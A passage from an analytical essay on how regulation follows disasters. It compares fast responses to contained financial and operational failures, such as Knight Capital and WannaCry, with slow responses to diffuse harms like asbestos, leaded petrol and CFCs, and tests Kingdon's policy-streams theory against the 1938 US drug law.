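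Knight's loss was an especially clear case of a contained loss. One program at one firm caused it, the firm itself bore it, and the records showed every order. But the SEC had no gap in the law to fill, because the Market Access Rule already required the checks that Knight lacked. Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with the orders coming in. It had not connected the account that received the unwanted shares to its automatic limits on financial risk. Its chief executive had not certified that year that the firm's controls complied with the rule.

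In October 2013, fourteen and a half months after the accident, Knight agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The settlement was the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty was less than 3 per cent of what Knight had lost in the accident, so the accident must have been the stronger warning to other brokers.

The Knight case shows that an existing regulator can have the right rule in place before an accident and still fail to prevent it. Small losses may be enough to get a rule written, but firms also have to follow it, and the SEC did not find out that Knight had failed to do so until after the loss.

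The SEC then voted on 19 November 2014 to adopt a new rule, Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity (Regulation SCI), according to the law firm Davis Polk's summary, *SEC Adopts Regulation SCI to Strengthen Securities Market Infrastructure*. The SEC had run a voluntary programme for reviewing stock exchanges' computer systems. Regulation SCI made the programme's practices mandatory and extended them to clearing agencies, which settle trades, and to some other trading systems and data providers.

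Knight's accident was only one reason for this. Milbank's *SEC Adopts Regulation SCI to Strengthen Controls* (2014) lists it beside two other failures of 2012, the botched stock market debuts of Facebook and of the exchange operator BATS. The regulation fits those two failures better than Knight's, because both involved exchanges, which it covers. The version proposed in March 2013 covered brokers only if they ran large enough trading systems of their own, according to WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*.

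| Event | Response | Level of response | Lag from the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash, 6 May 2010 | Preliminary staff report | Inquiry | 12 days |
| Flash crash, 6 May 2010 | Pauses in single stocks, 10 June 2010 | Agency rule (exchange rules approved by the SEC) | 35 days |
| Flash crash, 6 May 2010 | Market Access Rule, 3 November 2010 | Agency rule | 6 months, but proposed almost 4 months before the event |
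| Knight Capital, 1 August 2012 | $12 million penalty, 16 October 2013 | Enforcement of an existing agency rule | 14½ months |
| Knight Capital, 1 August 2012 | Regulation SCI, 19 November 2014 | Agency rule | 2 years 3 months |

None of these responses went further than an agency rule, and none needed to. The slowest took a little over two years, compared with the decades between the Torrey Canyon spill and the Oil Pollution Act.

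### Outside finance: Three Mile Island and WannaCry

On the evening of the Three Mile Island accident, nobody could estimate the harm in dollars. Very little radiation had escaped, but officials contradicted one another, and about 140,000 people left the area. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened twelve days before the accident. The contained-loss view would explain little about this case if it depended only on losses in dollars.

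A regulator already existed, however. President Carter appointed the Kemeny Commission to investigate the Three Mile Island accident, and its report led the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reform operator training, emergency planning and control room design. In December 1979, about nine months after the accident, the plant operators founded and funded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The institute set standards for running a plant, inspected its members' plants and tracked each one's performance, so the operators of badly run plants had to answer to the rest of the industry.

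This commitment was formally voluntary, but the operators had unusually good reasons to keep it. A second accident at any plant would have harmed every operator, and the regulator had just shown that it could stop issuing permits to the whole industry. An industry without a regulator probably would not have inspected itself so seriously.

After Three Mile Island, foreign governments asked for the American reports and revised their own training and emergency plans. The International Atomic Energy Agency reassessed its safety standards, which stayed voluntary, and in 1982 it began sending experts to review plants when governments invited them. No treaty followed until after Chernobyl. Three Mile Island had exposed faults in American supervision that the United States could correct alone, and it had not harmed any other country.

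The WannaCry case shows the same difference between domestic and international action. In May 2017 this ransomware, a program that locks a computer's files and demands payment to release them, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. In Britain, it locked files at over a third of the trusts that run the National Health Service's hospitals and other services. Some uninfected trusts shut down their systems as a precaution because central advice had been slow to arrive. By evening an independent researcher had bought a domain name, which stopped the spread. Chatham House estimates that the attack cost the health service £92 million and the world around $8 billion.

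Britain already had a National Cyber Security Centre, which was new but had the technical standing to coordinate the response. After the attack, the government centralised its handling of cyber crises and added cyber risks to the work of its central emergency unit. Chatham House counts this as significant institutional change after a limited crisis. These reforms are hard to place on the scale from inquiry to treaty, because they changed what officials do in an attack. They did not require software companies to sell safer products or hospitals to install updates, even though the attackers had used a known flaw.

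The attack led to almost no binding international action. Governments condemned the attack on hospitals, which may have clarified what states regard as off limits. But Chatham House explains that no international institution had jurisdiction or a procedure ready. Investigators later attributed the attack to a group linked to North Korea, so a useful treaty would have had to restrain a state with little interest in signing one.

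WannaCry's worldwide cost was about seventeen times Knight's loss, but it did not lead to much more regulation than Knight's accident did. This makes more sense if the response depends on whether someone already has the authority to act rather than on the size of the loss.

### Long-Term Capital Management and the crisis of 2007–08

The near-failure of Long-Term Capital Management in 1998 is the best reason to doubt that small losses lead to rules in finance, as the examples so far suggest they do. It was an American hedge fund, a lightly regulated investment fund for rich clients and institutions, and it had borrowed many times its own capital to bet on small differences between prices. After Russia defaulted on its debt that August, the bets lost money at the same time. The fund lost more than $4 billion in a few months, roughly ten times what Knight lost in 2012.

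The Federal Reserve Bank of New York feared that a sudden collapse would force the fund's lenders and trading partners to sell everything at once. The New York Fed brought them together that September, and fourteen banks and securities firms put in about $3.6 billion to keep the fund going while it wound down its positions.

The episode met most of the contained-loss view's conditions. The losses could be counted, the losers were among the most powerful firms in the world, and the United States had several financial regulators. A group of federal officials studied the episode and in 1999 recommended more disclosure and more careful lending, but no binding limit on hedge funds' borrowing followed. In 2000 Congress instead exempted most privately negotiated derivatives, the kind of contract the fund had used heavily, from federal regulation.

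This changed only after the crisis of 2007–08. American mortgage lending collapsed, large institutions failed, and the damage passed from bank to bank until credit froze in many countries at once. Chatham House puts the loss in asset values at more than $2 trillion. The United States passed the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010, nearly two years after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. Banking supervisors from the main economies agreed Basel III, a set of standards on how much capital banks must hold. It is not a treaty, and each country has to write it into its own rules.

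Chatham House concludes that existing institutions made this possible. Central banks and finance ministries had emergency powers, the G20 group of large economies gave governments a place to coordinate, and everyone was suffering the same kind of harm. This explains why governments could act once the crisis came better than it explains why they had not acted earlier, since most of the same institutions existed in 1998. Chatham House also says that people understood how financial trouble spreads, which helped them agree on a response, but the New York Fed had understood this well enough ten years earlier to arrange a rescue.

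So a standing regulator is not sufficient either, even when the losses are in dollars and the victims are banks.

### Why the pattern stops at operational failures

Knight's accident was an operational failure: a system or procedure did not work as its owner intended. Someone could identify the missing check and write a rule requiring it. The danger at Long-Term Capital Management came from its total borrowing, which no lender could see because each knew only its own share. The fund had made legal trades with willing lenders, no system or procedure had failed, and no single loan was the mistake.

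The two kinds of rule also cost different amounts. A check on outgoing orders requires some software and adds a tiny delay, and it protects the broker from ruin. A limit on borrowing costs every bank and fund some profit in every good year. This is why having powerful losers isn't enough to bring about a rule. The banks that rescued the hedge fund had lost money, but they had also profited from lending to it and similar funds, and they wanted to keep doing so. Stricter limits would have helped the taxpayers and homeowners of 2008 most, but they were scattered and didn't yet know they had anything to lose.

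A risk spread across a whole system rarely falls within one regulator's powers. The SEC could write the Market Access Rule alone because it already supervised brokers. In 1998 no single American agency had authority over hedge funds' borrowing, banks' lending and the contracts between them, and some of the lenders were foreign. New limits would have required a statute and some agreement with other countries, so reformers would have faced the same obstacles as if no regulator existed.

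The successful rescue also made reform less likely. The fourteen firms absorbed the loss before it could spread, and the wider collapse that the New York Fed feared never happened. Anyone who proposed a costly rule had to argue from a hypothetical disaster, whereas after Knight's accident the SEC could list the actual orders involved.

The flash crash involved both kinds of problem. Exchanges could halt trading in a single stock when its price became absurd, and a rule for doing so came 35 days later. But many trading firms had also stopped buying at once, which was a problem across the whole market, and Schapiro could only raise it as a question.

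A supporter of the catastrophe view can still object that these regulators were created because of disasters. Congress created the SEC in 1934, after the crash of 1929 and the Depression, and the Steamboat Inspection Service after the Sultana. On this account, small losses were enough in 2010 because an earlier generation had already suffered a large one. The objection has considerable force, but it doesn't hold everywhere. The United States licensed civilian nuclear reactors from the beginning of the industry, and Britain opened its cyber security centre before WannaCry.

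The reforms after the 2008 crisis were partly meant to let regulators handle risks to the whole financial system through their routine work. Supervisors now score the world's largest banks on how much damage their failure would do. A bank that scores above a threshold automatically faces closer supervision and must hold more capital, even if it has lost nothing. Supervisors can act on this score as the SEC acts on trading losses, but they had no such score until after the crisis.

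## The view that diffuse harm is regulated late, after proof and substitutes arrive

Stock market supervisors can act within weeks because exchanges record what each firm lost and when, but nobody keeps a comparable record of what people breathe. Around 1970, a British medical student breathed asbestos dust from damaged pipe insulation in the tunnels under the Middlesex Hospital in London. He became a senior surgeon and died at 47 of mesothelioma, a cancer caused mainly by asbestos. His family won £1.15 million in compensation in May 2000. Gee and Greenberg open *Asbestos*, their history of the mineral, with his death, and estimate that asbestos could kill 250,000 to 400,000 people in the European Union over the following decades.

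People who hold this view think diffuse harm leads to strict rules only after scientists have proved the cause and industry has a substitute to sell. Until then, they argue, a product can kill far more people than any accident and stay on the market.

### Why spread-out harm waits

According to the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), a collection of histories of hazards that regulators were slow to control, prevention costs money soon and everyone can see who will pay, while the costs of doing nothing come later, are harder to measure and fall on people who are harder to identify. Olson's latent groups are at a further disadvantage here, because many victims don't know they belong to one.

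The public also notices concentrated losses more. Zeckhauser points out that Americans saw a catastrophe when about 130 people died in an airliner crash near Pittsburgh in 1994, but not when, by his count, about 1,000 people died in car crashes that same week. He calls this the "catastrophe mentality" and thinks it distorted energy policy. Too little radiation escaped at Three Mile Island to cause even one expected case of cancer, yet the accident helped stop the construction of new American reactors for decades. Coal was more dangerous than nuclear power, but the public noticed its victims less because they were scattered.

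There is evidence against part of this. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, a review of research in psychology and economics, found more evidence against catastrophe aversion than for it. Someone averse to catastrophe would prefer a hazard that kills one person every year to one with a one-in-a-hundred chance each year of killing a hundred people, though both kill one person a year on average. Zeckhauser could still be right about which losses people notice, because the review covers what people prefer when they consider both kinds of loss, which they seldom do outside a study. If diffuse harm is regulated late because people don't notice it, the public cares no less about its victims but rarely hears about them.

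### Asbestos: a hundred years from warning to ban

Large-scale asbestos mining began in Canada in 1879. In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported that asbestos dust had injured workers' lungs and that its particles looked like jagged glass under a microscope. A year later Montague Murray, a London doctor, saw a 33-year-old asbestos worker who said the nine other people in his workroom had all died at about thirty. Murray described the case to a government inquiry in 1906, but added that factories now took considerable trouble to control the dust. Nobody checked whether the nine had died, and the inquiry left asbestos off its list of causes of industrial disease.

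Murray's reassurance was hard to refute. Asbestos diseases take ten to forty years to appear, so a study of sick workers measures the effect of dust levels from decades earlier. The factory's owners can reply that they have cleaned up since, and another generation must pass before anyone can test that claim, by which time the factory will probably be cleaner still. Gee and Greenberg call this gap in the evidence the "latency lacuna".

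People also underestimated the danger of asbestos because they judged it by the healthy survivors. When Gee visited British asbestos plants in the 1980s as a trade union adviser, workers told him about the pensioners who came to the annual party after twenty or thirty years in the dust, but this evidence left out the workers who had died from it.

Smoking made it harder to prove that asbestos had caused a worker's lung cancer. Asbestos alone multiplied the risk of the disease by about five and smoking alone by about ten, but the two together multiplied it by more than fifty. A company could blame cigarettes for almost any particular case. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll showed that long-serving workers at one asbestos factory had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer. The British government took another thirty years to accept the disease as grounds for compensation, and then only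 in people who also had asbestosis, the lung scarring that asbestos causes.

The timing of Britain's asbestos rules only partly fits the claim that regulators wait for proof. In 1930 the first proper health survey of asbestos workers found asbestosis in 66 per cent of those who had done the job for at least twenty years. The world's first asbestos dust regulations followed in 1931, but they covered only parts of the manufacturing process, and inspectors brought two prosecutions under them in 37 years. By 1964 most experts also accepted that asbestos caused mesothelioma, sometimes after only months of exposure. Britain did not decide on a complete ban until 1998.

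A lack of substitutes doesn't explain those years either. Many American oil refineries used mineral wool for insulation in the 1940s and 1950s, and substitutes existed for most uses of asbestos by the 1970s. Gee and Greenberg blame the substitutes' slow spread on asbestos cartels and on the low price of asbestos, which left out the cost of the disease. They cite an estimate that the Netherlands would have had 34,000 fewer victims if it had banned asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993.

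### Leaded petrol and the firms that could give it up

In the 1920s American oil companies began adding tetraethyl lead to petrol to stop engines from knocking. The additive severely poisoned a few workers and exposed the whole population to small amounts of lead. *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, by Needleman and Gee, describes how differently the authorities treated the two kinds of harm. Herbert Needleman was one of the scientists the industry later attacked, so the account comes partly from a participant.

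In 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust from leaded petrol would hang in the air of busy streets. The petrol went on sale anyway. Then at least eleven workers at plants and laboratories handling the lead additive died, some after violent hallucinations, and New York State banned leaded petrol. The surgeon general called a conference for May 1925, where Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that poisoning among the public would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before anyone noticed.

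The manufacturer suspended sales while a committee of scientists investigated. The committee had seven months and studied 252 garage workers, drivers and factory workers. It found no good grounds for a ban, but said that longer exposure might prove harmful and urged the government to keep studying the question. The government did not, and for the next forty years General Motors and the Ethyl Corporation, which made the additive, carried out and paid for all the research on it.

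The industry's leading toxicologist, Robert Kehoe, compared workers who handled the additive with men in other jobs at the same plant. He found lead in both groups and concluded that it was naturally present and could not be very harmful. Critics objected that the second group had probably breathed the same fumes. Kehoe then tested farmers in a remote village outside Mexico City, found lead in them too, and took their level as natural. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson, who had learned to measure tiny traces of lead while dating the Earth, challenged this conclusion. He and his colleagues showed that modern people carried about 600 times as much lead as their pre-industrial ancestors, so Kehoe had never tested an unexposed person.

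The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol in 1973. The chemical companies Ethyl and DuPont sued, but the EPA won on appeal, where the court held that action under the Clean Air Act "should precede, and hopefully prevent, the perceived harm". Needleman's best-known study, which linked lead in children's milk teeth to lower intelligence scores, came out in 1979. Regulators acted on strong suspicion, six years before some of the most important evidence was published.

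The car industry's interests had also changed. General Motors sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, and in 1970 it announced that it would meet the Clean Air Act by fitting new cars with catalytic converters, which lead ruins. Converters also mattered in Europe. In 1981 the British government refused to require lead-free petrol, and a well-funded campaign group called CLEAR took up the issue. In April 1983, with an election close, a royal commission advised the government to seek lead-free petrol, and the government accepted the advice within half an hour of its publication. Britain still needed its European partners to agree. Germany came to support the change because it wanted converters to protect its forests from exhaust fumes.

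A substitute had been available from the start. Thomas Midgley, the General Motors chemist who discovered the lead additive's use in petrol, drove to an engineers' meeting in 1921 on a blend containing 30 per cent alcohol and praised the blend there. After General Motors invested in lead, he and his superior denied that any alternative existed. According to Needleman, a DuPont employee told him decades later, at a dinner with plenty of wine, that the company would not spend $100 million developing a safer additive because its economists expected petrol sales to level off. The remark is weak evidence, but it fits what DuPont did in court.

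### The ozone layer: thirteen years or two

Midgley also invented chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published the hypothesis that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. More ultraviolet light would cause more skin cancer, but the extra cases would be spread across the world and over decades, and no doctor could tell them from cases that would have happened anyway.

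The United States banned most uses of CFCs in aerosol cans in 1978, but the chemical industry successfully lobbied against wider controls for about a decade after the 1974 warning. In May 1985 Joe Farman and his colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning sharply each spring. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required developed countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

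The treaty came thirteen years after the hypothesis and a little over two years after the report of the ozone hole. *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment* gives neither figure and describes the whole episode as an "immediate" global response to Molina and Rowland's warning. That is defensible if it refers to the first national measures, such as the aerosol ban, but it is a strange description of the treaty, since factories went on making the gases during those thirteen years.

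At least four things contributed to the treaty, the first of which was measurement. A British station had been recording ozone over Antarctica since the 1950s, long before anyone worried about CFCs, so Farman's team could show the change, much as the Woods Hole scientists could in Buzzards Bay. People could now see an invisible risk on a map, in a particular place and season. The hole did not prove the cause, however. Scientists still disagreed about how far CFCs were responsible when governments signed the Protocol, and the aircraft measurements that largely settled the question came out shortly afterwards. *How the Montreal Protocol Applied the Age-Old Philosophy of the Precautionary Principle* (Morris, 2021) also credits a petition that forced the EPA to draw up a plan for protecting the ozone layer long before the science was certain. Alan Miller, the lawyer who wrote the petition, advised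 on that paper.

Diplomats had also done much of the groundwork. The UN Environment Programme had brought governments together to negotiate, and in March 1985, two months before the report on the hole, they signed a framework agreement, the Vienna Convention, which contained no limits on CFCs. This suggests that diplomacy alone could produce a treaty but not a strict one, and that the discovery of the hole helped governments agree on limits later.

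DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, had opposed regulation, but by the time of the treaty it had substitutes that it expected to sell at a profit, and it supported international limits. This removed the strongest opponent in American politics and made it easier for the Reagan administration, which disliked regulation, to push for a strong treaty. The substitutes cost more than CFCs, so few customers would have switched voluntarily. DuPont needed a rule to create the market, and the rule had to be international so that foreign competitors could not keep selling the cheaper CFCs. Substitutes helped make regulation possible, but the prospect of regulation had also given DuPont a reason to develop them.

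Governments probably needed all four factors to agree on a treaty two years after the ozone hole was reported. Without the hole, they might have kept negotiating for years, and without the earlier talks they would have had to start from scratch in 1985. The treaty would have been hardest to reach without DuPont's change of position, because asbestos and leaded petrol both stayed in use for decades while their makers had nothing to gain from a ban.

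The Protocol began with modest limits and made them easy to tighten. In March 1989 ministers in Brussels accepted the need for a complete phase-out, and the treaty's members agreed to one in 1990. They later used the treaty to restrict other gases, as at Kigali in 2016. Farman was relieved, but he credited the approaching end of the problem to "good fortune rather than good judgement".

| Hazard | First credible warning | First lasting limit | Full ban or phase-out | Lag to first limit | Lag to ban |
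|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos, Britain | 1898 | 1931 | 1998 (decided) | 33 years | 100 years |
| Leaded petrol, United States | 1922 | 1973 | 1995 (completed) | 51 years | 73 years |
| CFCs, international | 1974 | 1987 | 1990 (agreed) | 13 years | 16 years |

Some of these dates are disputable. *Ethyl lead gas history* reports that leaded petrol had left the American market by 1986, when the legal limit was already very low. The choice of cases matters more. The European Environment Agency acknowledges that regulators must also weigh the cost of restricting too much, but its histories of asbestos and lead begin with warnings that turned out to be right. Such cases cannot show how many similar warnings were false alarms, or how often officials dealt with a hazard so early that it left little history to write. However, according to PreventionWeb, a website on disaster risk, five stories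 in the agency's second volume, published in 2013, show the benefits of responding quickly.

### Love Canal and the making of an event

A diffuse harm can be regulated before it is proven if something turns it into a public event. The emergency declaration at Love Canal in August 1978 did this, and the story filled the national news until October. In 1980 *Time* magazine put toxic waste on its cover, the television networks broadcast documentaries, and polls found that 80 per cent of Americans wanted prompt federal action to find and clean up abandoned dumps. Congress passed the Superfund law in December 1980. House members were also more likely to take the environmental side on bills tied to Love Canal than on other environmental bills of the same year. On average, bills tied to the five famous disasters did not show this effect.

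In 1999 the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein used Love Canal as a main example of what they call an *availability cascade*. People tend to judge how likely a danger is by how easily they can think of an example, and a vivid news story supplies one. People who know little about the subject then take their neighbours' alarm as evidence, while doubters may keep quiet to avoid seeming indifferent to sick children. Reporters and politicians respond to what looks like general alarm, and their attention produces more stories and more fear. Activists who understand this can deliberately start a cascade or keep one going.

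Kuran and Sunstein object that laws made in this way respond to public attention instead of risk. They doubt that anyone had shown the waste at Love Canal to be as harmful as the public believed, and Superfund committed the country to an expensive programme while larger dangers got less attention. Zeckhauser describes a later example, in which parents demanded that American schools remove asbestos that posed little risk, and schools that were short of money paid heavily to do it.

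Defenders of such laws can reply that the alternative was usually no law at all. Before the emergency, scattered complaints from people who lived near companies' dumped waste had not persuaded Congress to pass a clean-up law. British asbestos policy supports this reply. In 1979 a government inquiry recommended tighter dust limits and licences for contractors who removed asbestos. The government did not carry out the recommendations until Yorkshire Television showed a two-hour documentary in 1982 about Alice Jefferson, a 47-year-old woman with mesothelioma who had worked at an asbestos plant for only a few months. Doll's research had proved the link with lung cancer almost thirty years earlier without bringing about these measures, yet he was among those who criticised the programme as unscientific and emotional.

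Asbestos therefore provides evidence for both sides. Parents in America pushed schools into wasting money on a small risk, while a documentary in Britain pushed the government into acting on a large one. Public attention moved officials in both countries, but it was no guide to whether the danger justified the expense. British officials had an inquiry's report to help them judge that. Kuran and Sunstein are right that attention is a poor measure of danger, but governments would not necessarily have chosen better targets without it, since the British government left asbestos alone before 1982 even though it was a good target.

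### Climate change: proof without an adequate rule

Climate change is the hardest case for the claim that diffuse harm is regulated once proof and substitutes arrive. The UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change said in 2021 that humans had unequivocally warmed the planet. Governments began much as they had with ozone, signing a framework convention in 1992 and leaving the limits for later. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits for rich countries, but the United States never ratified it. The Paris Agreement of 2015 lets each country choose its own target and has no penalty for missing it. Many countries have their own binding climate laws, but the world still burns far more fossil fuel than it did in 1992.

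Visible disasters have done little to speed up the regulation of diffuse harm. Legal Planet's *Environmental Disasters and Regulatory Failures*, a short commentary by environmental lawyers, cites a European heat wave that killed more than 30,000 people, many times the death toll of the Bhopal leak. Scientists thought climate change had more likely than not caused the heat wave, but nobody could say which of the dead would have survived in a cooler climate, and no single company had caused the heat.

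The comparison with CFCs suggests that a good substitute is not enough if the most powerful companies in the industry cannot profit from it. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they could develop a replacement with the same chemists and sell it to the same customers. Fossil fuels run most of the world's transport, heating and industry. A coal company's main asset is coal, which loses its value under a strict rule, and mostly other firms make solar panels. Leaded petrol also fits this explanation, since alcohol was available as a substitute for fifty years but policy changed only after car makers needed lead-free fuel.

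Supporters of the view can answer that cheap substitutes for fossil fuels are recent. Solar power and batteries became competitive only in the 2010s, and steel, cement and long flights still lack a cheap alternative. On this reading, the late rule that the view predicts has not arrived yet. The answer is reasonable, but no evidence could count against the view unless its supporters say how late is too late. Britain banned asbestos about 25 years after substitutes existed for most of its uses. By that standard, strict limits on fossil fuels would not be overdue until about 2040.

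## The view that disasters only release laws already prepared

When a television documentary pushed British ministers to act on asbestos in 1982, they already had an inquiry's recommendations to adopt. Some political scientists think most laws that follow a disaster come about this way. On their view, the disaster determines when a law passes, but its contents come from earlier work on the subject. If they are right, the amount of harm matters less than whether someone has a proposal ready when it happens.

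### Kingdon's three streams

The theory comes from John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, in which he asked why governments take up some subjects and ignore others. He described three processes, or "streams", that run largely independently.

The first is the recognition of problems. A bad condition can last for decades before a disaster or a new statistic persuades officials that the government should fix it. The second is the development of proposals. Specialists in agencies, universities and interest groups draft ideas and criticise one another's work, and the ideas that survive tend to be workable and acceptable to the other specialists. This takes years and can go on while the public has no interest in the subject. The third is politics, which includes elections, changes of government and shifts in the national mood.

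A law becomes likely when a recognised problem, a workable proposal and a favourable political moment coincide. Kingdon thought somebody has to bring them together, and called the people who do so "policy entrepreneurs". They may be civil servants, senators, lobbyists or academics. They often start with a solution and wait for a problem to attach it to, so a law passed after a disaster may do little about what caused it.

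The theory fits the oil-spill bill that reached the House eight days before the Exxon Valdez ran aground, and the Market Access Rule, which the SEC proposed before the flash crash. But it is easy to confirm in hindsight, because members of Congress introduce thousands of bills and a historian can nearly always find an old one that resembles a new law. A fairer test compares the bill as it stood before the disaster with the law that passed afterwards. The American drug law of 1938 can be tested this way because one of the people who drafted the original bill wrote the law's history a few months after it passed.

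### Five years of argument over a drug bill

The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 banned adulterated and mislabelled products but did not require anyone to test a drug before selling it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), then part of the Department of Agriculture, mostly looked for violations after products had gone on sale. Ballentine (1981) writes in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, an article for the FDA's magazine, that by the 1930s the Act was widely recognised as obsolete, but people disagreed bitterly about its replacement.

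In 1933 Rexford Tugwell, an assistant secretary of agriculture, asked the FDA's chief, Walter Campbell, whether the existing law was adequate. Campbell confirmed its weaknesses, President Roosevelt approved a revision, and a small group began drafting in late March. In *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, David Cavers recalls that he and the other outside advisers made some suggestions but that most came from the FDA. He calls himself "a biased judge" of the result. Senator Royal Copeland of New York, a doctor, introduced the bill on 12 June 1933 and later admitted that he had not read all of it.

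The law barred the FDA from spending public money to lobby Congress, but the agency could exhibit harmful or useless products that it had little or no power to stop. A newspaper columnist named its display the "Chamber of Horrors". One exhibit was Banbar, an extract of horsetail weed that some diabetics took instead of insulin.

Makers of patent medicines led the opposition, and newspaper and magazine publishers feared for their advertising revenue. The *New York Times* put the bill on its front page only once, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries. Industry lawyers did not expect to block a law altogether, so they drafted milder bills. According to Cavers, there was a real risk that Congress would pass one of these, and the drafters of the original bill made concessions to avoid it.

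Three disputes took up most of the following years:

- **Seizures.** The FDA could seize a dangerous or fraudulent product in many places at once, and the maker then had to defend it in each court. In 1935 the Senate voted 44 to 29 to allow only one seizure of a mislabelled product unless it was imminently dangerous to health.
- **Advertising.** The drafters wanted the FDA to police it. Patent medicine makers preferred the Federal Trade Commission, which could do little more than order an advertiser to stop.
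- **The courts.** Apple growers wanted judges to be able to overrule the government's limits on the lead and arsenic that sprays left on fruit.

Both chambers had passed a bill by June 1936, when the House rejected a compromise on advertising by 190 votes to 70. The Senate passed another version in March 1937, but the House did not act on it that year. Ballentine writes that most of the arguments were over by then, but according to Cavers's history, Congress was still fighting over advertising and the courts in 1938.

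### Elixir Sulfanilamide

Sulfanilamide was a new drug that cured streptococcal infections, and doctors had used it safely as a tablet and a powder. In June 1937 a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, reported that customers in the South wanted a liquid. The company's chief chemist, Harold Watkins, found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze. The company's laboratory checked the mixture's appearance, flavour and smell, but nobody tested it on animals or looked up the published studies showing the solvent was toxic. Massengill sent out 633 shipments, beginning in early September.

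On 11 October doctors in Tulsa, Oklahoma, told the American Medical Association that patients had died. The association's laboratory identified the poison and warned the public. The FDA assigned nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to find the remaining medicine. They went through sales slips, often with only a patient's first name to go on. One inspector found a bottle on a man's grave, where his family had put it by custom.

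FDA inspectors recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons of Elixir Sulfanilamide that Massengill had made. The rest killed people in fifteen states, many of them children with sore throats. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (1995), a medical journal article, puts the number of deaths at 105. Cavers, writing soon afterwards, knew of at least 73 and perhaps more than 90.

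Selling an untested poison as medicine was legal. The FDA could seize the product only because its label was false, since an "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol and this one had none. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no legal power to recover it.

### What the deaths changed in the law

Within weeks Copeland introduced a short bill on new drugs, and Representative Virgil Chapman of Kentucky introduced a more complete one. Copeland's bill prohibited shipping a drug across state lines unless it was generally recognised as safe or the secretary of agriculture had found it "not unsafe for use". The House committee added Chapman's text, with minor changes, to the bill that had been before Congress since 1933. Roosevelt signed the Act on 25 June 1938, eight and a half months after the first reports from Tulsa.

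The earlier bills had no such requirement. Cavers thinks the disaster could quite possibly have happened even if one of them had been law, although the FDA would then have had a better reason to seize the drug. So the deaths greatly changed the Act's content, as well as its date. The FDA, which had been an agency that confiscated bad products, became increasingly involved in judging new drugs before anyone could buy them.

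This does not fit the theory well. The drafters of 1933 had instructions to keep the FDA's existing role. Cavers writes that a licensing system would have protected consumers much better if it had been feasible. But he was sure Congress would not have accepted anything so ambitious, and doubted that the science was ready. After the deaths, the Senate passed Copeland's limited version of licensing without debate.

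Kingdon's supporters can reply that the idea of requiring approval before sale was already decades old. In 1901 contaminated vaccines and antitoxins caused outbreaks of tetanus that killed several children. According to *History of Federal Regulation*, an account critical of the FDA, the Biologics Act of 1902 then required federal approval of every vaccine and similar product before sale. Whether or not Copeland had that law in mind, Congress had a precedent.

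The deaths made much less difference to the older disputes. In March 1938, five months after the poisonings, Congress left drug advertising to the Federal Trade Commission, as the patent medicine makers wanted. On 1 June the House passed the main bill with a clause that let any of more than eighty district courts suspend a regulation nationwide. The secretary of agriculture had warned that he would rather keep the old law than accept the clause. Negotiators from the two chambers softened it, but the poisonings were unrelated to apples and had not persuaded the apple growers who wanted the clause to give way.

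It is uncertain how much sooner the law passed because of the deaths. The FDA says in its history that the public outcry propelled the bill through Congress. The Food and Drug Law Institute's *Commemorating the 80th anniversary of the Passage of the 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (2018) is more cautious, calling it difficult to say how long the law would have taken without public support, or whether it would have passed at all. Cavers thought there had seldom been reason to doubt that some law would pass, and that the real fight was over whether it would be worth having. He also says the public hardly knew about the bill. Five months after it became law, consumer groups were still writing to the FDA to ask what had happened to it. Perhaps people were outraged by the drug but knew little about the bill, and Congress responded to the outrage by passing the bill it was already considering.

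### Who connected the deaths to the bill

In *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), Carpenter and Sin examine the usual explanation of such laws, which they call the "tragedy narrative". In this account, a dramatic event causes a public outcry that pushes elected officials to regulate. It is an alternative to capture theory, which holds that industries obtain regulation for their own benefit. They note that scholars have applied the narrative to very different events, including the publication of Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle*, the Bhopal gas leak and the birth defects that the sedative thalidomide caused over several years.

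A tragedy and the outcry over it do not fully explain the law that follows, because officials also interpret the tragedy. In 1937 the most important of these officials was Campbell, who had helped draft the 1933 bill. In a public statement, he complained that the FDA had to act against the elixir on "a technical and trivial charge of misbranding". He then listed older harms, such as deaths and blindness from the drug dinitrophenol, liver damage from the painkiller cinchophen, and poisoning from radium preparations. He concluded that the only remedy was a comprehensive new food and drug law.

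That conclusion did not follow from the deaths alone. Congress could have passed Copeland's short bill on untested drugs without passing the larger bill. Campbell presented the elixir as one example of a general failure, for which his agency already had a general solution. This is what Kingdon means by joining a problem to a proposal. *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, published in Reason, a magazine hostile to most regulation, gives a less flattering version. In it, the American Medical Association broke the story and the FDA then took the public attention for itself, with reporters accompanying its inspectors as they flew around the country. Both versions give the officials a larger part than the tragedy narrative does.

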